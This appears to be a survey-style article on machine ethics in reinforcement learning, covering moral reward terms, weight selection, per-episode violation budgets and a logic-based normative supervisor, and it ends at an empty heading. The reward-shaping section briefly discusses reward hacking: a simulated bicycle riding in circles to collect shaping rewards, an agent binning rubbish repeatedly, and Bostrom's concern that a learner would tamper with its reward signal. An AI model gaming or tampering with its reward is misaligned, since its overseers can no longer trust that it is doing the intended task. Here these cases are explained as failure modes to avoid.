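# Teaching Reinforcement Learners to Respect Social Norms and the Welfare of Others

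## Why a reward-seeking agent ignores the people around it

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines behave towards people and other machines, and how to build machines that behave well. Since about 2020, a growing share of this research has used reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. Researchers want to train a learner to do its task while taking everyone else into account. The difficulty starts with the reward, which designers usually write with the task in mind. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) observe that task rewards tend to leave out whatever would make an agent safe around people or sensitive to their needs.

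The acting agent is the learner whose behaviour the designers want to shape. "The others" are all the other people, animals and machines in its environment.

### How a reinforcement learner chooses

Researchers usually model the learner's environment as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) sets out the standard form, which has five parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is standing and which doors are open. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for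 less.

The agent's aim is to collect as high a return as it can. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over time:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The value function *V*^π(*s*) is the agent's expected return if it starts in state *s* and follows π. The Q-function *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) is its expected return if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows π. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. An agent that knows the optimal Q-function can follow such a policy by taking the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

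The agent does not have these values at the start and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the entry a little way towards what it has just found:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here η is a small step size, *s*′ is the state the agent reaches, and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the entries. With either method, *r* is the agent's only information from the world about what is good or bad. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, call such agents "rational in the narrow sense", meaning that they are very efficient at reaching the goals somebody has specified for them.

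### The robot and the sleeping resident

Suppose a robot in a care home has to carry linen to a cupboard. Its designers want it to be quick, so they subtract 1 point for every step until it arrives. The short route takes 6 steps but passes a resident's bed and wakes her. The long route takes 9 steps and disturbs nobody. Without discounting, the returns are −6 and −9, so the trained robot takes the short route. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are about −4.7 and −6.1, and it makes the same choice.

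The robot disregards the resident's sleep because its reward does not include it, not out of malice or a judgment that her sleep is unimportant. Better sensors would not change this. If the designers added a variable to the state that records whether she is asleep, the robot could distinguish the two situations, but it would learn the same values for both because the rewards are identical. Her sleep would affect the robot's choice only if waking her reduced its reward, for example because she then got up and blocked the corridor for four steps. The short route would then total −10, and the robot would take the longer one.

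That robot would look considerate, but Knoks and Slavkovik explain what is still wrong with it using the philosophical idea of fittingness, which is whether an agent responds to the right features of a situation. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds to the right feature, while someone who gives the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes does not. The robot is like the second donor. It avoids the corridor because the corridor is blocked, not to let the resident sleep, so it would wake the resident again if the corridor were widened.

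Researchers use the term "negative side effect" for this kind of harm, which an agent causes while pursuing its goal and which its reward does not penalise. The obvious fix is to penalise the robot for waking the resident. A penalty of more than 3 points would reverse its choice, and adding such moral terms to the reward is the most common remedy in the field.

An agent trained alongside others may not learn to consider them, even though ignoring them often lowers its own reward. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes an experiment with two reinforcement learners in a game where a pedestrian and a vehicle must interact. One learner had only the task reward. The other had extra reward terms for predictable outcomes, aligned values and awareness of who held the advantage. The second learner performed about as well as a language model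 working from the same principles and showed several traits of successful human coordination, while the first fell short. The second result is expected, since agents tend to pick up traits their reward encourages. The first is more informative, because that learner could have developed the same traits through the task and did not. This is only one game, though, and a game with different incentives could produce a different result.

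Designers can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour instead of writing one by hand. The method assumes that the behaviour is at least roughly optimal and looks for a reward function that would make it so. For example, a nurse in the care home might always carry the linen by the 9-step route. If she minds each step as much as the robot does, the short route must have some further penalty of more than 3 points for her, and an algorithm can infer this by watching her. It cannot infer the reason from her walks alone. She may be protecting the resident's sleep, the floor on the short route may be slippery, or she may like the view from the other corridor. These explanations fit the data equally well and lead to different predictions only in new situations, such as a night when the bed is empty.

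### Norms and welfare

The robot lacks both knowledge of norms and concern for welfare, which are easy to confuse. Norms are the standards by which a community marks behaviour as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Welfare is how well things go for the individuals around the robot, and "concern" for it means only that the robot's choices depend on how they fare. In the example, both gaps lead to the same mistake, since waking people at night is bad for them and care homes generally forbid it.

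A robot can break a norm without harming anyone. Suppose the home's rules forbid it to enter a bedroom without the occupant's permission. One afternoon the occupant is out, and the robot could take a shortcut through her room without disturbing anything or leaving a trace. A robot can also do harm that no norm covers. Suppose the home's noise rule applies from ten at night to seven in the morning, and the robot rattles past at two in the afternoon and wakes a resident who is dozing after a bad night. An agent that knew only the rules would get the second case wrong, and an agent that tracked only welfare would get the first one wrong, at least in the view of the people who made the rule.

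Knoks and Slavkovik give the philosophical background to this split. Right and wrong belong to a "deontic" family of categories, along with obligatory, permitted and forbidden, while good and bad belong to an "evaluative" family, along with better and worse. Following the philosopher Selim Berker, they note that goodness comes in degrees and depends on what the alternatives were, while rightness does neither. A reinforcement learner's reward is a number, so it suits welfare fairly well, but a prohibition written as a number becomes a penalty the agent will accept for a large enough gain. If waking the resident subtracts 2 points, the short route scores −8, which is still better than −9, so the robot takes it and wakes her.

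Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* that a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in a way that serves the welfare of the whole group. It need not conform to social norms as such, though norms are perhaps "useful tools and/or byproducts" in pursuing that aim. Simulations in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) give some support to the idea that norms are good tools. One learning agent joined three experienced ones in an environment with apple fields that could dry out, and together they collected clearly more reward when a set of shared norms was in place. But some of the norms had weaker effects, possibly because obeying a prohibition that protected the fields also meant eating fewer apples. The study measured welfare as total reward, which doesn't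 show how the apples were shared out.

On the welfare-first view, an agent treats norms as tools for promoting welfare, so it will drop them whenever it estimates that doing so would be better for everyone's welfare overall. That estimate may be poor. With the rule about bedrooms, the robot doesn't have to guess how much a resident cares about her privacy.

### Helping someone and sharing a space

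Much also depends on the agent's purpose. In an assistive setting, the agent's task is to help a particular person achieve their goal, whereas in a shared setting, the agent has its own task and the way it carries out that task affects other people.

In Abel and colleagues' Burning Room problem, a person tells an assistive robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route goes through it and may destroy the robot, while the long route avoids it but leaves a 5% chance that the object burns before the robot gets there. The robot does not know whether the person values the object or the robot more, but it can ask, for a penalty of half a point. Abel and colleagues treat the person's preference as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The agent assigns probabilities to what it cannot see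 and updates them as evidence comes in. They calculate that, when there is a fire, the long route is worth 5.7 points whatever the person prefers, while the short route is worth 6.5 if the person values the object more and −11 if the person values the robot more.

They conclude that in a fire the robot should ask first, but their own figures support this only in some cases. Ignoring discounting, asking beats both routes only if the robot thinks it between about 63% and 97% likely that the person values the object more. Below that range, the robot does better to take the long route at once, and above it, to go straight through the fire. Still, an agent that is unsure what somebody wants can have a reason to find out, and that reason comes from the same calculation that determines the rest of its behaviour.

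The robot in the Burning Room has to satisfy only one person, but the agents in Alamdari and colleagues' examples share their surroundings with others. In one example, a robot chef cooks in the kitchen of a university dormitory, where it ought to clean up afterwards, leave some milk for the next student and keep allergens away from other people's food. In another, several agents cross a small map to an exit and lose 1 point per step. The shortest path runs through the garden of an agent called Alice, who loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives her losses no weight takes the shortest path and tramples the flowers.

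Neglect is easier to miss when an agent only shares a setting with people than when its task is to serve them. An assistive robot that misreads the person it serves fails at its task, and that person is likely to complain. The chef that finishes the milk still cooks a good dinner and earns a high return. Such an agent may also know very little about the people it affects. *Be Considerate* (2021), an earlier paper from Alamdari's group, allows for an acting agent that does not know which others exist, let alone what they want. The care-home robot fits both cases. The home bought it to help the residents, but while it is carrying linen, the woman asleep in the corridor is a bystander.

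### How the field took up the problem

Machine ethics took shape as a field at a symposium held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in autumn 2005, which some later papers call a 2006 workshop. AAAI's abstract distinguished machine ethics from computer ethics, which dealt with hacking, privacy and other ways people misuse machines. *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) summarised the meeting for a wider readership. Reinforcement learning received little attention at the symposium. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Bill Hibbard complained that all the papers on implementation used logic, except one that used neural networks, and that a symposium on machine ethics should at least consider building ethics into the values that reinforce behaviour. The organisers had rejected his own paper, so he was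 not a neutral witness, but the field later moved in the direction he proposed.

Abel and colleagues made the case at more length in 2016. They argued that systems built on logical rules need every rule in advance and cannot learn what is ethical or act sensibly while they are unsure of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that a clever enough reinforcement learner would tamper with its reward signal instead of doing its job. Abel and colleagues replied that this applies to an agent that maximises the rewards it observes, whereas an agent that knows its reward function will judge its plans, including any plan to tamper, by that function. Even if they are right, the care-home robot can know its reward function perfectly, never tamper with anything, and still wake the sleeping resident.

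A parallel line of work is called AI alignment. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) describes machine ethics as the attempt to build ethical theories into machines, and alignment as the attempt to make machines behave as people intend, often using human feedback. The two overlap heavily when both use reinforcement learning.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and uses a scale from the philosopher James Moor. On this scale, the care-home robot is an "ethical-impact agent", a machine whose work affects people although nothing in it deals with ethics. An aircraft autopilot is an "implicit" ethical agent, because its designers built in safety without any explicit ethics. An "explicit" agent uses ethical knowledge to make decisions, and a "full" agent can also justify its judgements,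 which so far only humans do.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), is the survey that covers reinforcement learning in particular. They searched seven databases, found 605 results and kept the relevant work published before 4 January 2024. It is unclear how much they kept, because they give 62 papers in the introduction and 48 in their account of the selection. Publications rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023.

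Vishwanath and colleagues sorted the papers by which part of the learner the researchers had modified, with a few papers counting twice:

| Part modified | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reward function | 22 |
| Policy | 8 |
| Value function | 3 |
| Objective function of the training algorithm | 2 |
| Something else, such as the set of available actions | 4 |

Changing the reward function is the most common approach, and it has a practical advantage because the designer can leave the rest of the learner alone and use any standard algorithm. But this means most of the field relies on somebody being able to put the right moral considerations into numbers, and Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the papers do not specify who decides what counts as right.

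They also found that very few teams test their agents in the same environments. The main exception is a loose family of problems about sharing resources fairly. Most other environments are used by only one group. One example is the "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks an agent's way and the agent has to learn to take it to a bin instead of throwing it at the other agents. Because they share so few environments, researchers have mostly compared their methods with agents that have no ethics. These comparisons can show that a method has some effect, but they give a designer little help in choosing between two methods that both beat such an agent.

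## Adding a moral term to the reward

Designers can make a learner take account of others by scoring its effect on them and adding that score to the task reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *R*_task(*s*, *a*) + *w* × *R*_moral(*s*, *a*)

The moral reward is negative when the agent does something harmful or forbidden, and some designers also make it positive for good deeds. The weight *w* sets how many points of task reward one unit of moral reward is worth. Knoks and Slavkovik describe the reasoning behind this method as follows: if moral good and evil are just further goals to specify, ordinary training algorithms can pursue them along with everything else. They call this reasoning sensible but very general. The designer still has to decide what goes into the moral reward and how large *w* should be.

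### Setting the penalty by hand

For the care-home robot, let the moral reward be −1 whenever the resident wakes and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, *w* has to be above 3, as before. Suppose the resident sleeps more heavily than the designers thought, and the robot wakes her on only half of its trips. The short route is then worth −6 − *w*/2 on average, against −9 for the long one, so *w* has to be above 6. If she wakes on one trip in ten, *w* has to be above 30. If repairs lengthen the detour to 15 steps, the threshold for a resident who always wakes rises from 3 to 9. With the original routes and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 1.8 if she always wakes on the robot's third step.

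None of these facts changes how bad a broken night is for her. Whether that is a problem depends on how the designers chose the weight. If they think one broken night is as bad as five extra steps, they should set *w* to 5 and accept that the robot will take the short route past a resident who wakes half the time. But designers may instead pick a weight because it produces the behaviour they want in testing. A weight of 5 sends the robot the long way round when it is tested near a light sleeper, but the same robot will take the short route past a heavier sleeper and wake them on half its trips.

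A huge weight is not a safe default either. Suppose the long route carries a 1% risk of waking somebody, and the designers set *w* to 1,000 as a precaution. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot taking the long route loses 6.1 points for its steps and at least another 4.3 in expected penalties, wherever along the route the risk falls. Standing still for ever loses only 10 points, so a robot that can wait will never deliver the linen.

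### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Reinforcement learning researchers used extra rewards long before they applied them to ethics. In "reward shaping", the designer gives the learner small rewards for progress so that it learns faster, but the learner can end up collecting these rewards instead of reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of seminar slides, describes a toy problem in which a bicycle loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. The designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle earns more by going round for ever than by arriving. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had encountered the same problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

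Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are free of this danger. The designer gives every state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from *s* to *s*′:

*F*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The bicycle now loses on the way back whatever reward it gained on the way out. The extra reward also doesn't change which action is best in any state. An optimal Q-value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides of that equation and rearranging gives the same equation for the problem with the extra reward, with each Q-value lowered by Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) does not depend on the action, the Q-values of all actions in a state drop by the same amount.

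A moral term must be able to change which policy is optimal, and potential-based rewards cannot do this. Suppose the care home's designers give a potential of −5 to every state in which the resident is awake, and 0 to all others, including the state in which the robot has delivered the linen. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 points when she wakes and gets them back on delivery, so the short route is still worth −6 and the robot still takes it. Wiewiora (2011) proved that potential-based rewards lead to the same updates as starting the learner with the potentials as its initial Q-values. Designers could therefore use them to steer a robot away from the bedside early in training, but the effect would fade as its estimates improved.

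Ng and colleagues also showed that any extra reward outside this family may change the optimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policy, but it adds nothing moral. A moral term meant to change the trained agent's behavior must therefore come from outside the family, where the designer has no general guarantee against unintended behavior such as the bicycle riding in circles.

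### Taking the moral term from human behaviour

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to spare designers most of the work of listing every moral consideration in advance. In one of their examples, the developer of a shopping robot writes a reward only for finding items and paying for them. The robot learns the rest, such as helping a lost child, from records of how ordinary people behave. The people in the records need not be doing the robot's task, so the data are easy to collect.

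Their method, ethics shaping, compares the agent with people in each state. On the human side, every recorded choice counts as a vote for that action in that state, and the votes give a probability *p*_H(*a*) that a person would take action *a*. The agent's own probability *p*_A(*a*) is higher for actions with higher Q-values. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a measure that is zero when they match and grows as they differ. The extra reward for action *a* is

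- −*c*ₙ*D* if *p*_H(*a*) is below a low threshold and the agent is more likely than people to take the action,
- +*c*ₚ*D* if *p*_H(*a*) is above a high threshold and the agent is less likely than people to take it,
- 0 in every other case.

The designer chooses the two thresholds and the weights *c*ₙ and *c*ₚ. The penalty depends on how far the agent's whole policy in that state is from the human policy, so it does not measure how bad the action is.

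Wu and Lin tested the method with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, in three small environments. In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for any other move. Sixteen babies are on the floor, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square hurts a quiet baby and comforts a crying one, but the task reward includes neither effect. There are 48,620 shortest routes, all of 18 steps, so the robot has many ways to treat the babies better without taking a longer route. With ethics shaping, it ran over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than without it, and learned the task about as fast. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people in the data, because it could plan a route that took the babies into account, while they reacted only to babies next to them.

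In the other two environments, the agent drives on a road with several lanes, losing 20 points for a collision and gaining half a point for driving straight. In Driving and Avoiding, injured cats lie in some of the lanes. The shaped agent hit far fewer cats than an ordinary learner, with no significant change in collisions or task reward. In Driving and Rescuing, the agent has to drive to elderly people with dementia who are stranded in traffic. The shaped agent rescued many more of them than an ordinary learner but earned slightly less task reward, which is expected because each rescue may require a lane change.

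However, no humans took part in these experiments. Wu and Lin generated the "human" records with random walks programmed to follow ethical rules. In Grab a Milk, the walks followed the rules with a probability of 0.95. The results show that the method can recover rules from data that contain them. Whether real records contain them depends on whether most people behave ethically under normal circumstances, which is Wu and Lin's central assumption.

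Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, object that an agent that learns from people will match their habits, whether or not those habits are ethical. If most of the night staff at the care home are tired and take the short route past the bed, ethics shaping could reward the robot for doing the same. The method can also treat unusual behavior as wrong, such as turning into the linen cupboard when nearly everyone in the records walks straight past it. Wu and Lin ask for data from people with many different goals, which should help with the cupboard but would not help with a bad habit that everybody shares.

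### Calculating the smallest sufficient weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write the moral reward by hand and let an algorithm find its weight. They define a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms together with a function that grades actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). They include the grades because norms alone would miss good deeds that go beyond duty. To calculate the moral reward, they subtract 1 point for each norm the agent breaks and add the grade of any praiseworthy action. Blameworthy actions that no norm forbids score 0.

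Each policy then has two values, one for the task and one for morality. Because the analysis keeps them separate, this is multi-objective reinforcement learning. A policy is *ethical* if it never breaks a norm and earns the maximum possible reward for praiseworthy actions. The designer wants the ethical policy with the highest task value.

The next step is to find the weight that makes an ordinary learner settle on that policy. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its task value on one axis and its moral value on the other. For a given weight *w*, the learner settles on the policy with the highest score, which is task value plus *w* times moral value. Only a minority of policies score highest at any positive weight. These form the convex hull, which an existing algorithm can compute. The designer then needs only the two points on the hull with the highest moral values. The smallest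 sufficient weight is the one at which their scores are equal, and any weight above it will also work.

For the care-home robot, the two points are (−6, −1) for the short route and (−9, 0) for the long one, which gives a threshold of 3. If the resident wakes half the time, the first point moves to (−6, −0.5) and the threshold rises to 6. The designers could have done this by hand in such a small case, but the method also works when there are too many policies to list.

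Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate it on the Public Civility Game, in which the learner finds rubbish in its way. Throwing the rubbish aside hurts the other agent only if it happens to be standing there, and carrying the rubbish to the bin takes longer. The learner gets 20 points at its destination and loses 1 at every other step. The moral reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. The convex hull contains three policies:

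| Policy | Task value | Moral value | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm against hitting | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from solving 0.59 + 0.24*w* > 1.43 + 0.12*w*. The regimented policy earns half the moral value of the ethical one, which suggests it uses the bin only when throwing the rubbish would hit somebody. A designer who tried a weight of 6 and checked only for injuries would see nothing wrong. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with ordinary Q-learning for 5,000 episodes (complete runs of the game). The agent settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

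They prove that a sufficient weight exists for every finite environment in which an ethical policy exists. This partly answers the worry that an agent will accept a penalty whenever the gain is large enough. In a known environment, the designer can find the largest possible gain and set the penalty above it. If the gains change, for example because the care home adds a bonus for fast delivery, the designer has to recalculate the penalty. The proof also covers only the finished policy, so the agent may still throw rubbish at the other agent many times during training.

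The condition that an ethical policy exists, which philosophers express as "ought implies can", is strict. If every route through the care home carries even a 1% risk of waking somebody, no policy that delivers the linen is certain to keep the norm. Such a policy does not count as ethical, even though it may be the best possible. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also set aside genuine moral dilemmas, in which norms conflict and the agent must break one of them. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses badly does no more harm than a person would.

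The guarantee depends above all on the moral reward being correct. The bicycle example shows how it can be wrong. In the Public Civility Game, the agent can bin the rubbish only once. If it could also take the rubbish out again, the policy with the highest moral value would bin the same piece over and over, and that policy would count as ethical under the definition. The algorithm would then find the smallest weight that guarantees this behaviour.

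Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extended the method to several values in a set order of priority, again finding the weights automatically. In their example, an autonomous vehicle has to balance safety, comfort and getting to its destination, and its behaviour depends on the order of the values.

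### Harm that averages out

A weighted sum has a further limit even when the moral reward is correct. Suppose one robot wakes one resident every night, while another wakes nobody for nine nights and ten people on the tenth. Both wake an average of one person a night, so a penalty of *w* per person lowers their average reward equally, even though many people would not consider them equally bad.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. In their No Killing task, the agent loses 10 points for killing a harmless creature, such as a cow, but can feed itself by farming instead. An agent trained without the penalty killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of episodes and earned a return of about 37. With the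 largest weights on the penalty, killing almost stopped and the return fell to about 31, a 16% drop. A large enough weight therefore worked in this task, as the convex-hull argument predicts.

The methods differ when the designer tolerates some violations. Singh and colleagues compared a fixed weight with a method that raises the weight when the average number of violations is above a set limit and lowers it when the average is below. They also built an objective that scores each episode separately. With *v* violations in an episode and a budget of *k*, the score is

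*u* = σ(12(*k* + 0.5 − *v*)) × *R*_task − *ρv*

Here *R*_task is the episode's total task reward and *ρ* is a small penalty for each violation. The function σ drops smoothly from close to 1 while the agent is within its budget to close to 0 once it goes over. An agent that exceeds the budget loses nearly all credit for the task in that episode and cannot make up for it by behaving well in the next. The agent also needs to observe its running totals, since the right action depends on how much of the budget is left.

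With a budget of one kill per episode, these were the results in No Killing:

| Method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Weight adjusted to an average limit | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the fixed weight killed nearly twice as often on average, in exchange for its higher return, which explains part of its much worse tail. The adjusted weight allows a fairer comparison with the per-episode budget, because those two agents killed at almost the same average rate, and the difference between their tails was small. The difference was much larger in a second task, where the agent could harvest eight units of wood per episode before each further unit counted as a violation. At similar returns, the agent with the adjusted weight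 had more than one violation in 55% of episodes, against 10% for the agent with the per-episode budget. Singh and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and one run in the wood task collapsed, but the results still give a designer a reason to look at the worst episodes as well as the average.

They also tried fitting the score to pairwise comparisons between recorded episodes instead of writing it by hand. The labels came from their own rule, so the fitted score should have agreed with it. But in one task, no recorded episode had more than one violation, and the fitted score ranked an episode with three violations above an episode with one. Any moral reward learned only from well-behaved examples could have the same problem.

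### Norm terms for a pedestrian and a vehicle

The moral rewards so far mark particular acts as good or bad. Many norms of everyday movement, such as the unspoken understanding about who goes first at a crossing, are harder to link to a particular act. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* takes its reward terms from 3,456 encounters in which two people controlled a pedestrian and a vehicle on a screen. Both players started with 50 points and lost points for changing speed, and whoever crossed first gained another 50. After a collision, the vehicle's player ended with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

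The researchers compared successful encounters with failed ones and then trained two reinforcement learners. The task-only learner was rewarded for progress and for its own expected score, and lost points for speed changes and collision risk. The norm-trained learner had the same kinds of terms and three more:

*r*_norm = *r*_task + 0.01 × Δ*W*/100 − 0.01 × max(0, *E* − 5.27) − 0.02 × |*S* − 90|/90

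*W* is the two players' combined expected score, so the learner's reward rises when that total rises. *E* measures how long the outcome stays uncertain, and the learner is penalized when it exceeds a level taken from the human games. *S* is the sum of two angles, one for each player. An angle of 0° means the player acts only for itself, and 90° means it acts only for the other. The sum is near 90° when one player pushes ahead and the other gives way.

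One of the study's three principles is awareness of who has the advantage, but the formula has no separate term for it and uses total welfare instead. The angle term also doesn't depend on who gives way. A vehicle that always pushed ahead of pedestrians who always yielded would incur almost no penalty from that term.

By the end of training, the predicted probability of a collision was about 0.05 for the norm-trained learner and 0.15 for the task-only learner. The sum of the angles settled near 90° for the norm-trained learner and at 75° for the task-only learner, which suggests that the task-only learner had a more aggressive style. The comparison somewhat favors the norm terms, because the norm-trained learner was rewarded partly for the angles themselves. It also had twice the penalty for collision risk (0.030 against 0.015) and a smaller reward for progress. These changes in weights may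 account for some of the drop in collision probability, but the study did not test this by training a learner with the new weights and no norm terms.

A tournament gives more independent evidence because it used the game's own scores. Ten policies, including imitators of human players and small networks trained to copy language models, played each other for 1,000 games per pair. None of them kept learning during play, unlike agents in the social dilemmas where researchers have also tried moral rewards. The norm-trained learner had the highest individual score and the highest combined score with its partners. The task-only learner did fairly well for itself but left its partners much worse off.

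Somewhat surprisingly, the norm-trained learner earned more points for itself than the task-only learner did. A learner that had fully mastered the task reward should be hard to beat on its own score, at least against the kinds of partner it trained with. The task-only learner's lower score suggests that it had not found the best selfish policy in its 256,000 training steps. The norm terms may have worked partly as a shaping reward does, by leading the learner to a way of crossing that was better for both players and that it was unlikely to find by itself.

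## Enforcing written norms with logic

Many of the norms that a care-home robot should follow already exist in writing, as laws or house rules. Instead of inventing a moral reward, a designer can translate these norms into a formal language and let a program work out what they require in each situation. Suppose the home has three rules about a resident's bedroom:

1. Do not enter the room at night.
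2. If you enter it at night, be silent.
3. In an emergency, you may enter.

### How norms differ from safety constraints

Engineers already use logic to keep reinforcement learners safe. They often write constraints in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In shielding, a program uses such a constraint and a simplified model of the environment to calculate in advance which actions might lead to an unsafe state. It then blocks those actions, or at least the ones whose risk exceeds a set probability. This suits a rule like "never drive down the stairs", because the designers have nothing further to require of the robot once it has broken the rule.

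Norms describe ideal behaviour, but they still matter after someone has fallen short of it. Suppose the designers join the first two bedroom rules into one constraint: the robot never enters at night, and whenever it enters at night it is silent. The rule about silence then has no effect, because a robot that stays out satisfies both halves, and a robot that enters has broken the constraint whether or not it is silent. Philosophers call this kind of rule a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that comes into force when another obligation has been violated. Another example from the literature is the duty to kill gently if one kills, which is paired with the duty not to kill.

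If a program treats the rules as plain statements, the third rule produces a contradiction during an emergency at night, because the robot both may and may not go in. Norms can also conflict when nobody has written an exception, for example if another rule requires the robot to collect every supper tray by midnight.

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation (O), prohibition (F) and permission (P). Forbidding something is the same as making its opposite obligatory, and a vertical bar introduces a condition. The bedroom rules become:

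- F(enter | night)
- O(silent | night and enter)
- P(enter | night and emergency)

Writing the rules out exposes a gap. The duty of silence applies to any entry at night, even one the third rule permits, so a robot that entered during a fire and shouted for help would break it. A nurse would see that the duty was not meant for fires, but a program needs a fourth rule to make that exception.

### Filtering out forbidden actions

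*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), describes a module that checks a trained agent's options before the agent acts. It uses defeasible deontic logic, which lets a program draw a conclusion from a general rule and withdraw it when an exception applies. For example, a prohibition on entering a room becomes a defeasible rule, and a permission to enter becomes a "defeater", which blocks the prohibition but cannot establish a conclusion itself. Other rules state that one thing counts as another, such as "rolling through the doorway counts as entering".

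At every step, the supervisor works as follows:

1. It translates the current situation into facts, such as "it is night", and combines them with the rules into a logical theory.
2. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the actions that break a norm, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value among the rest.
4. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it fulfils minus the number it violates, and the agent chooses among the top scorers.

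On an ordinary night, the prover derives that entering is forbidden, and the supervisor removes the move through the doorway. In an emergency, the defeater blocks that derivation, so the move stays available. The home can change its rules without retraining the robot, and the supervisor can log each violation with the facts at the time.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the module on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets. Pac-Man gains 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches him. After he eats a special power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while and he can eat them for 200 points each. The vegan norm forbids this. A "vegetarian" version protects only the blue ghost. The same trained policy played 100 games under each set of norms:

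| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, plus a norm against risky places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The vegan norm lowered the score by about 292 points per game, somewhat less than the 340 the uneaten ghosts would have added. So the supervisor did little harm to the rest of Pac-Man's play.

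The supervisor could not prevent the remaining violations. Pac-Man could get stuck in a corner with a scared ghost next to him, or between two of them, where any move might count as eating one. He could also reach a power pellet and a ghost in the same step. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied. Neufeld and colleagues used the violation logs to identify four risky places in the maze and wrote a norm against entering them, which removed the last violations in the vegetarian game. But people had to find these places and write the norm themselves.

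### Teaching the learner about the norms

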